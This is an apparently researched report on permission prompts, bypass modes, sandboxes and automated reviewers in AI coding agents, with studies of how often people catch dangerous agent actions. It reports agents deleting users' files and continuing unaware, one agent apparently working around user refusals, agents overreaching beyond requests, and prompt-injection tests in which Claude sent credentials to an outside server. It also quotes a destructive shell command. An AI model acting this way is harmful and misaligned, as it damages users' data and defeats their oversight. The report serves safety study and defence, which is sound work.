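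Google, which makes Chrome and earns most of its money from advertising, also lobbied against the setting. According to PPC Land, noyb called the figures in Google's lobbying paper far-fetched and said the paper assumed a central switch to turn off all advertising, which the Commission had never proposed. Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, says intensive lobbying led the Council to drop the setting. Several governments also had their own reasons for dropping it. Germany and France feared it would damage European businesses, and Germany wanted the Commission to assess its effects first.

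## Permission prompts in AI coding tools and how users turn them off

In Claude Code, Codex and similar tools, users can let the agent run everything without asking. This single setting replaces a long series of separate decisions, similar to what the EU's member states removed from the cookie proposal. Anthropic has published figures on how many people do this, and two surveys from 2026 asked developers how they treat the requests they still get.

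### What a coding agent asks about

After the user describes a task to a coding agent, the model proposes an action. The program around the model, called a harness, carries out the action and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. For some actions, the agent uses built-in tools that read, search and edit files. For the rest, it writes shell commands, which are lines of text that start other programs. These commands can do anything the user's account can do, from running tests to erasing a disk.

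Most of the trouble with permission prompts comes from shell commands. The harness performs built-in file edits itself, so it can identify which file will change. For a shell command, it has only the text, which can have different effects on different computers.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* compares what several tools allowed by default earlier in 2026. (YOLO, short for "you only live once", is a nickname for running an agent without prompts.)

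| Tool | Changing files in the project | Using files elsewhere on the computer | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | Optional |
| Codex | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses to write | On |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | On |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses | Optional |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Asks | Refuses | Optional |

The two middle columns cover only the built-in tools. For shell commands, all of these coding tools except Cursor had between 75 and about 150 built-in rules that check the text of a command to decide whether it can run without approval. A sandbox limits which files a command can reach. Codex and Cursor turn their sandboxes on by default. When a command fails in the sandbox, they offer to run it again outside, which adds another confirmation request.

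### From approving each action to bypass mode

In late November 2026, Anthropic described six permission modes for Claude Code:

- Manual mode, which asks before most file edits, shell commands and network connections
- a mode that accepts file edits in the working folder, along with a few common commands there, including the one that deletes files
- plan mode, in which the agent explores, proposes a plan and normally can't edit anything until the user approves it
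- auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions instead of the user
- a mode that refuses everything Manual mode would ask about, for work that nobody is watching
- bypass mode, which runs almost everything immediately

Auto mode has replaced Manual mode as the default for new sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor.

Users can also write allow rules. A narrow rule might cover only "npm test", which runs a project's tests, while a broad one covers every command that begins with "python". Deny rules, which forbid a type of command, apply even in bypass mode.

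When Claude Code asks for permission to run a shell command in Manual mode, one of the answers approves the command and switches to auto mode. Users therefore see a way to stop the requests at the moment one annoys them. In Windows Vista, by contrast, the switch that turned off administrator prompts was hard to find.

Bypass mode takes more effort to turn on. Users have to enable it when they start the program, usually with the "dangerously-skip-permissions" option, and accept responsibility in a warning dialog. Claude Code records the acceptance and doesn't show the dialog again. Anthropic warns that the mode offers no protection against unintended actions or planted instructions, and advises people to use it only in isolated environments where the agent can't damage their system.

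Even in bypass mode, Claude Code asks before it runs a command that it recognizes as deleting the whole disk or the user's home folder. In the terminal, it refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes. A recent version lets users turn off this last prompt too, with a variable named CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS.

OpenAI's Codex has separate settings for what the agent can do and when it has to ask. *Agent approvals & security* says that by default the agent has no network access and a sandbox typically confines it to the current project. The user then chooses an approval policy. OpenAI lists three common ones: Codex can ask before any command outside a trusted set, ask only when it needs to leave the sandbox, or never ask. A user can therefore stop the requests and keep the sandbox. "Full access", the equivalent of bypass mode, removes both the requests and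 the sandbox.

Other companies give much the same reason for moving away from manual approval. Gomes and McPeak of Cursor wrote that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. Cursor now offers an automated reviewer, as do Codex and Claude Code.

### A rising approval rate

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic reported 93% in its earlier account of auto mode. If the company counted the same way both times, the refusal rate fell from 7% to 3%.

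The increase is surprising because allow rules should lower the approval rate. A rule for a harmless command removes requests the user would have approved, so a larger share of the remaining requests should be worth refusing, as with the hospital that retired the alerts its pharmacists always overrode. Better models may have outweighed this effect by proposing fewer bad commands, or people may be reading the requests less. Users who refused often may also have moved to auto mode and dropped out of the figures.

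Anthropic interprets the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. An approval rate can't establish that, for the reasons given at the start. Much stronger evidence comes from Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, in which testers approved most of them.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people who work with agents have not simply stopped paying attention. A plan describes what the user wanted done in ordinary language, so the user can judge it without knowing shell syntax. It also usually comes before the edits begin, when changing direction is still easy.

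But rejecting a plan is somewhat different from rejecting a command. In Claude Code, the option is "No, keep planning", and the user can then tell the agent what to change, so many of these rejections are probably requests for changes. People who choose plan mode also presumably want to review a plan. The 39% is good evidence that users read plans, but it doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one. A plan to "remove the old test data" can be sensible and still lead to a command that deletes the wrong folder.

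Approving a plan can also end the other permission prompts. The first option for accepting a plan normally switches the session to auto mode. If the user started the session with bypass mode enabled, that option switches it to bypass mode instead, so a single approval can cover everything the agent does from then on.

### How many people have turned prompts off

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand, and that the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules are broad. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command for an interpreter such as Python or Node, a program that runs whatever code it receives. These could be shares of all active command-line users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one this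 broad, or shares of the people with rules, in which case about a quarter of all users did.

A rule that lets the tool run Python without asking permits far more than it appears to, because a Python program can delete files, read passwords and send them to another computer. Refusing every "rm" command, the usual way to delete files, therefore doesn't prevent deletions. Anthropic says many people set up such rules for convenience. These rules may be more misleading than bypass mode, because the user still sees prompts for other commands and can easily believe that the approval system is working.

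Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. That figure is hard to interpret because it groups people who once clicked "don't ask again" on a harmless command with people who turned off every prompt.

The clearest figure is Anthropic's, which shows that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. Microsoft found User Account Control turned off in about half that share of consumer sessions on Vista (12%), although Vista's users were mostly ordinary consumers and saw prompts far less often. Both figures count sessions, so heavy users have more influence on them. Anthropic's figure also doesn't distinguish sessions in an isolated container, where Anthropic considers bypass mode acceptable, from those on a laptop that holds the company's passwords.

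### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how people supervise Claude Code as they get used to it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

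Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder is more skeptical, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubles with experience, but experienced users still let the agent finish without interruption in about nine turns out of ten.

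In Anthropic's sample of 500,000, users most often stopped the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Smaller groups had all the help they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds. Stopping a dangerous command was not among the common reasons. Claude classified the reasons, so the categories are approximate, but they suggest that users mostly watch whether the work is going well.

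Interrupting an agent works better for slow mistakes than for fast ones. A user can stop an agent that has spent five minutes on the wrong approach, but a deletion may take less than a second. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which is easy to watch, but the longest one in a thousand last more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen that long.

Part of the change may come from who kept using the tool rather than from learning. Anthropic grouped people by how many sessions they had completed, and those who disliked giving an agent so much freedom may have quit long before their 750th session. The people who remained could have been more comfortable with that freedom from the start.

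### What developers say about their own habits

*From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. The share who did so often or very often ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Overall, 64% often approved at least one type without close review.

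The 64% sounds worse than it is, because it includes developers who are lax about only one of the seven types. The bad habits seem to be concentrated in the same people. If every type had the lowest share, 21%, and developers' habits were independent across types, about 81% would often approve at least one type with little or no review, rather than 64%.

Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were about as likely as others to often approve some type of action without close review (61% versus 67%, a difference small enough to be chance). Code review gives a developer finished text and time to study it, whereas a permission prompt interrupts other work and requires the developer to predict what an action will do. But developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in each file, were more careful about four of the seven types of action, including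 destructive commands.

Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among developers aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also approve more requests. The gap could also arise because some respondents tick more boxes than others, which would make unrelated answers look connected. The survey can't show that learning about incidents makes anyone careless, but it gives little reason to expect that warning developers about them would make approvals more careful.

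*From Delegation to Action Approval* and *Let the Agent Do It?* both rely on self-reports. The latter combines 18 interviews with a survey of 115 software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered the permissions questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and many people probably do all three at different times. A third said they had become less careful over time. When asked about attention in a different way, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with fewer than half saying they read requests carefully.

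About three-quarters of the practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Nearly all were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, while 56.1% said they would never let an agent act as the system's administrator. If they behave as they say, they are inattentive mostly to the requests that matter least. But someone who has stopped looking at requests may not notice an important one.

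In the interviews, one participant complained that reading prompts defeated the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another called the careful reading exhausting. A third worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after repeatedly seeing the same kinds of request. One interviewee said that with a delivery due in three hours, they would test the result without reading anything.

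The participant who called careful reading exhausting had also refused several requests while debugging a program with Codex. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the participant felt that it had found a way around the refusals. It may have found a legitimate alternative, since agents usually try another method when a user blocks a command. But a refusal stops only one command, even if the user meant to rule out the whole approach, and the participant couldn't tell whether the new method avoided the problem that had led them to refuse.

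### A command that hides its effect

Reading every request carefully would still not be enough, because some commands mislead a careful reader. Suppose an agent is clearing out temporary folders and proposes this command, an example from Anthropic's documentation:

`find . -name '*.tmp' -exec sh -c "rm -rf \"$1\"/*" _ {} \;`

It appears to find everything with a name ending in ".tmp" and empty it. The "find" program runs a short script for each match, and "$1" in that script is meant to stand for the match's location. For a folder called "old.tmp", the script should run "rm -rf old.tmp/*", which deletes the folder's contents.

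The mistake is putting the script in double quotes, which makes the shell fill in "$1" before it starts "find". There are no matches yet, so "$1" is normally empty and the script becomes "rm -rf /*". That command tries to delete everything on the disk, and it runs once for every match. In single quotes, "$1" would have stayed as it was until "find" supplied a folder.

A programmer could read every character of this command and still approve it. Claude Code detects this mistake and treats it as an attempt to delete the whole disk, but Anthropic warns that the check can miss other mistakes.

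Some commands do harm that their text doesn't reveal. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a project that depends on a malicious software package. The agent asks to run "cargo build", the standard way to compile a Rust program. During the build, a script in the package reads the user's private login key and changes the user's shell settings. Clearer wording in the prompt wouldn't help, because even an expert would find nothing wrong with the command. The prompt would have to show which files the command will touch, and the harness doesn't have that information.

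A permission prompt can also offer approval for more than the proposed action. The same researchers asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex proposed a short script and offered an option to stop asking about "sed -i", a general command for editing files. A user thinking about one word could have given standing permission for many later edits.

### What goes wrong when agents damage files

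*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collects 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from the software site GitHub. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 describe a demonstrated attack, and the other 83 describe weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause damage.

They listed automatic approval as a contributing cause in 80 reports, uninformative prompts in 31, mistakes by the model in 168, and failures of the tools' own protections in 218. Most reports therefore had causes beyond the user's decision about a prompt.

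A Cursor user turned off the tool's delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The researchers used this loss as an example of a rigid policy. The user wanted to allow deletions for one job, but had to choose between protection that blocked the job and no protection from deletions at all. A permission that covered only the duplicates, or that expired when the job was done, would have limited the damage.

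Another agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home folder instead, because "~" is shell shorthand for that folder.

Where the researchers could tell whether the damage was reversible, it was permanent in 40% of cases, easy to repair in 31%, and repairable with considerable effort in the rest. In 42% of the cases of harm or demonstrated attack, the affected files were outside the project, where programmers can't use their usual version history to restore them. Users noticed the harm at once in most cases, but the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in about two-thirds of the cases where its reaction was known.

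These reports are much better evidence of how damage happens than of how often. Automatic approval contributed to 28% of them, but comparing this with the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode can't show whether bypass mode raises the risk. The reports cover 13 tools over two years, some authors may not have mentioned their settings, and people rarely file a report when nothing goes wrong.

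### Whether switching prompts off is careless

Herley's argument supports many users' decision to turn prompts off. Someone who gets 100 requests a day and spends ten seconds on each spends about 70 hours on them over 250 working days. If the agent can reach only a project with a recent backup, a bad command sets the user back by at most about a day's work. Reading the requests would have to prevent about nine such setbacks a year to save as much time as it takes, and for the reasons above it won't prevent all of them. The case for reading is weaker still when the agent runs in an isolated container without internet access.

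Users who turn off permission prompts may still supervise the agent in other ways, such as approving a plan, watching the work, reviewing the finished code or limiting in advance what it can access. Half of the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* set such limits, and 69.2% interrupt or redirect the agent as it works. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters and does not require approving every action.

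When a user turns prompts off, the danger from planted instructions also depends heavily on the model. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attackers' instructions succeeded in 0.09% of attempts against the newest Claude models in bypass mode and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex with full access. The test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser tools, and real attackers can adapt to a new model, so neither figure is a reliable forecast.

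The case against bypass mode is strongest when the agent can access something that nobody can restore, a situation where Herley's averages are a poor guide. A leaked password can't be made secret again, and someone watching the screen will usually see the leak too late to stop it. The loss may also fall on customers who had no part in the decision to use bypass mode.

There is little evidence that permission prompts prevent harm. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval as containing serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own modes, and flagged sessions are not typical, so the difference may not be due to the mode. Still, manual approval did not stop all serious harm. Anthropic published no such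 figure for bypass mode, so these data can't show whether the prompts are better than nothing.

Turning prompts off can be reasonable or reckless depending on what the agent can damage, but many people don't seem to decide on that basis. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much freedom they gave their agents, while the type of activity explained only 2.1%. Developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved most types of action without close review more often than others did. If caution depended mainly on the stakes, these developers should have been among the most careful. However, their agents may have had no access to the dangerous systems, and the survey measured freedom in general, not the use of bypass mode.

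## How often human reviewers catch a bad agent action

In 2026, Anthropic measured how many of 1,053 paid testers would catch a bad agent action. A research vendor had recruited them for a coding study, and they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

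Testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. That included 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

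With this many testers, chance could move their catch rate by only about two percentage points either way, so the gap between people and the classifier is real for these testers and commands.

The table also suggests that a person would add little as a second check behind the classifier. Testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%, so together they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. If people and the classifier made their mistakes independently, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. They probably refused fewer because a command that looks harmless to a classifier often looks harmless to a person too.

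Anthropic didn't publish how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in the experiment. Those numbers matter for comparing the two, because a reviewer who refused every command would catch every harmful one.

### Why testers missed the command early in a session

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The early figure is evidence against blaming the misses on fatigue, because five out of six testers approved the command when they had seen few prompts.

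If every tester had done as well as the early group, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. The decline during the session therefore accounts for about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. This estimate is rough because some habituation could occur within the first few prompts, but it suggests that most of the misses had other causes.

The decline may not be entirely due to fatigue. Anthropic says only that the command appeared "partway through each session", not whether its position was random. If it wasn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, for instance by clicking through faster. Anthropic also doesn't say how many testers were in that group. The overall average implies at most about 300, assuming the catch rate never rose above 17%.

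A catch rate of 5% is close to the 3% of permission prompts that Claude Code users ordinarily refuse. The two figures come from different groups of people, but they suggest that after 50 prompts the content of the command had very little effect on whether people approved it.

Several explanations remain for the early misses. Many testers may have already been in the habit of approving requests. Anthropic calls them professional testers, and a chart caption quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) calls them paid developers, so some had probably answered thousands of permission prompts before the study. They also had nothing of their own at risk, which seems to have made people less careful in the browser experiments too. Some testers may also have read the command without understanding it. Anthropic calls the commands clearly dangerous but hasn't published them, so outsiders can't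 judge how clear the danger was.

No group of testers received only a few prompts for the whole session, so the experiment can't show how much better people would do if an agent asked them twice a day. The best evidence on that is still the older dialogue-box study in which the researchers set the frequency of prompts themselves, but its task was much simpler.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published when it announced auto mode as the default. Willison accepted that automated review is better than constant approval, but noted that the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands through. He also wanted independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about planted instructions. People probably caught fewer dangerous commands in the artificial setting than they would with their own files at stake, but even at three times the measured catch rate, they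 would still approve more than half.

### How much more information helps

Anthropic's experiment can't show whether a tester who approved a dangerous command hadn't read it or hadn't understood it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the two in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* by varying what reviewers could see. Each of their 80 volunteers judged 12 requests from an agent in a session of about 20 minutes. Half of the requests were unsafe, so few of the misses can be due to unsafe requests being rare or the session being long.

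Most of the unsafe requests looked harmless on their own. In one scenario, a user lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent reads a document with planted instructions, copies the raw invoice rows into a file, and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted and the file name is unremarkable, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

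Each volunteer used one of four versions of the approval screen.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

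The short description is closest to an ordinary permission prompt, and volunteers who saw it caught only 45% of the unsafe requests. They had little chance of doing much better because the screen left out the facts they needed. Adding those facts produced most of the improvement. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but with 20 people per version, the difference between the last two rows could be chance.

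Reviewers took about 17 seconds longer per request with the best screen than with the short description, which adds up to 28 minutes a day for someone who gets 100 requests. They also found the best screen much more demanding. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the main risk when violations are rare, so the 24% might not last in real work.

An online game produced a similar catch rate with ordinary commands. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on 40,000 plays in which people approved or refused an agent's commands. Players missed about a third of the threats, even though they knew there were threats to find. Some commands were ambiguous. One gave the agent access to ".zshrc", a shell settings file that exposes passwords only if the user keeps them there. The player could not check whether the file held passwords, and a user who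 sees the same request in a coding tool may not remember whether theirs does.

People who are looking for dangerous commands catch roughly half to three-quarters of them, several times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The studies used different people and different commands, so the gap can't all be due to expectation. Still, it suggests that the testers missed many commands because they weren't looking, and that even with better prompts, people who do look would miss a substantial share.

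### Reviewers of agent-written code over seven months

A habit of approving may take months to form, much longer than a test session lasts. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this habit in records from GitHub, where agents propose code changes called pull requests. A reviewer can approve a pull request, ask for changes, or only comment. The study covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents in 2025.

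With experience, reviewers approved more and wrote less. The comment-only row below is what remains after the two kinds of verdict.

| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Only commented | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The approval rate rose less between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%, than between the two extremes compared in the table. It rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and stayed the same for the rest.

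The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation. They argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more often but inspect the code as closely as before.

That argument is weaker than it sounds, because comments measure the problems a reviewer reports, not how closely the reviewer reads. Someone who reads every line of good code may have nothing to report. It is also sensible to read less closely when trust is justified. And GitHub lets people review the same pull request several times, so better code can raise the approval rate without any change in standards. If a pull request needs one round of comments before approval instead of two, the share of reviews that are approvals rises from a third to a half.

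Yu and colleagues looked for signs that the agents had improved. The typical pull request stayed about the same size, and a reviewer's approvals followed the number of reviews they had done more closely than the calendar date. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate, especially for someone with only ten or so reviews. The makers of the four main agents all updated them during 2025. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, and they acknowledge that the rise in approvals would be rational if the code got better.

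Workload is another possible cause. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a growing backlog. This figure includes waiting time, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce.

Workload alone is the least convincing of the three explanations, because overloaded reviewers should have become more lenient with everyone. In the same projects, the approval rate for pull requests written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agents rose. The comparison isn't conclusive, since developers may have given agents the easier jobs and kept the difficult ones. Habituation and justified trust both fit the remaining evidence, and probably both contributed.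 Telling them apart would require knowing how many bad pull requests the reviewers approved early and late in that period.

### Defects that survive a check

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) could calculate a catch rate because they planted defects in agent-written code. They asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a planted defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The instructions warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

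Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least one further check, but the checks were often too general, such as running the supplied example again. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. A test with a cancelled charge looks thorough, but the code passes it. Only a test with a refund, or a close reading of the code, exposes the mistake. In five cases, participants ran a test that exposed the defect and still didn't recognize it.

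In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers caught the defect more often than beginners (57% versus 17%), although these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done, and the catch rate then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants didn't check more often in the second half, but more of their checks were relevant. One participant said the first results made them suspect a trap in the questions, so knowing that defects existed may have helped as much as practice.

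Seeing the agent fail seems to have made participants more careful only briefly. When a task with a hidden defect came straight after one in which the agent's code had visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the result is tentative, but it is consistent with a single success being enough to restore trust.

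These participants had minutes to study each piece of code, and users rarely spend that long on a permission prompt. The exercises also had no consequences, and one participant said they felt low-stakes and not worth more effort. Still, their mistakes are a reason not to treat every bad approval as rubber-stamping, since a person can check an agent's work, feel sure of it and be wrong.

### Approving actions nobody asked for

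People also approve requests they have read and probably understood. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through one day of email and travel plans. The assistant proposed 18 actions, each described in plain language. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and the other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond anything the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

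One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model reviewed the actions first, allowed some and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
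|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of the overreach, far more than the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers caught. The requests they reviewed were easier to understand, and seven of the 18 were overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command in a whole coding session. But overreach is less serious than a dangerous command, and 30 of these 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight, which many people would consider good service. Without that action, they blocked about 68%.

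Fatigue is an unlikely reason for the other approvals, because the participants made 18 decisions in less than two and a half minutes. More likely, they approved the actions because they seemed useful or harmless and nobody's real money or messages were at risk. A third of this group allowed the assistant to read their bank transactions.

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest result. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then usually approved the actions when asked. Participants personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never" for private information, although no necessary action used it. Participants couldn't have known that in advance, and may have wanted to keep the option open.

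The approval rate was 66.8% partly because strict people could choose "never" and then received no request, which left the remaining requests to more lenient people. This doesn't explain why the group blocked less overreach in total, because the total includes everything that the "never" rules blocked. People who had written rules may have felt already protected, but Yan didn't collect their reasons. Before the simulation, participants had said which kinds of action the assistant should never take on its own initiative, but they approved 24 of the 56 overreach actions of those kinds.

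After Yan corrected for the number of tests, only the difference between the people who wrote rules and those who approved every action was statistically significant. Yan also put the last recruits in the rules group instead of assigning them at random, to bring its size closer to that of the other groups, although the pattern was the same in the original random sample. The study simulated a single day, so it can't show how people would use such rules over months.

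The model's performance is perhaps the study's most useful result for deciding who should review an agent's actions. The model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who had read that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of. Seven of their ten requests were overreach, so the low-prevalence effect should have been weaker than in the group asked to approve every action. They still blocked slightly fewer overreach actions, though the difference could be due to chance. In such a short session, sending people fewer requests, more of them suspicious, did not noticeably improve their judgement.

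If the model had blocked every action it referred, it would have stopped all of the overreach but also three of the eleven necessary actions, including the user's ride to the airport.

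## Sandboxes and automated reviewers in place of the human approver

If users catch few dangerous actions when asked for approval, a tool can ask less often and protect them in some other way. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 59 academic papers and 21 agent products for how they involve people in security decisions. As of April 2026, 15 of the products asked for approval while the agent worked. The review describes several ways to reduce the number of requests, and each has a drawback.

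| Method | How it cuts requests | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Standing permission | Applies one approval to later actions of the same kind | Each approval widens what the agent may do |
| Sandbox | Lets commands run freely within fixed limits | Flexibility, and it protects only if someone has set the limits well |
| Plan approval | Asks once about the whole plan | The user doesn't see the individual steps |
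| Risk-based screening | Asks only about actions that a program rates as risky | Dangerous actions that the program misjudges run without a request |

Standing permissions are the most common method, and Wang and colleagues judge them the worst for long-term security. Users keep adding permissions and rarely remove them, as with the broad allow rules that many Claude Code users have written. Only two of the 21 products let people narrow an agent's permissions during a session.

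Wang and colleagues prefer risk-based screening. In tests, a research system called RTBAS used it to stop every targeted attack while losing only 2% of its usefulness. They say no product had adopted the method, but this seems to conflict with the release of auto mode in March 2026. They also treat the dominance of human approval in industry as evidence that it is more reliable than automated review. That argument quickly became outdated, since Claude Code no longer asks a person by default.

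### What a sandbox can enforce

In a sandbox, the operating system limits which files a command can change and which servers it can contact, without judging the command itself. The same limits apply to every program the command starts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox needs both limits. Without network limits, an agent under an attacker's influence could send private keys to a stranger, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox by changing files.

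Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read files, but they can write only inside the project and have no network access by default. In the sandbox, the malicious Rust package described earlier could still read the user's login key, but it couldn't send the key anywhere or change the user's shell settings.

The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The remaining prompts should be more worth reading, because they concern commands that need access beyond the sandbox's limits, but Anthropic hasn't published how often people catch the dangerous ones.

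Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Anthropic warns that the agent's file tools and its connections to other services run outside it. Sandboxed commands can still damage the project and send data out through any server the user has allowed.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files. The virtual machine needed access to Anthropic's servers, and an outside report showed that planted instructions could make the agent upload a user's files to an attacker's account there. Anthropic now rejects uploads that don't carry the virtual machine's credentials.

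Sandboxes also take work to maintain, since someone has to configure access to each new resource the agent needs. Virtual machines pose a further problem for companies, because their security software can't monitor what happens inside them.

A sandbox works even when a harmful action looks legitimate. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending login credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. A reviewer that compares actions with the user's instructions would find nothing wrong, because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections reliably stop this kind of attack.

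### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode still decides on individual actions, but a model makes the decision. A project that someone downloads can't switch them into auto mode through its own settings file, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Once a session is in auto mode, each action goes through up to five steps, which Anthropic described in March 2026:

1. Some actions run without review. The agent can read and search files, edit files inside the project, and do anything that a narrow allow rule covers. Auto mode sets aside broad rules, such as one for all Python commands, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the review.
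2. Other actions, including most shell commands and web requests, go to a fast filter. It answers only yes or no, and Anthropic tuned it to block when in doubt.
3. If the filter flags an action, the same model looks again and reasons through the case before it answers.
4. If the second answer is also to block, the agent gets a refusal with a reason. It also gets an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block.
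5. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the session has no user to ask, it ends.

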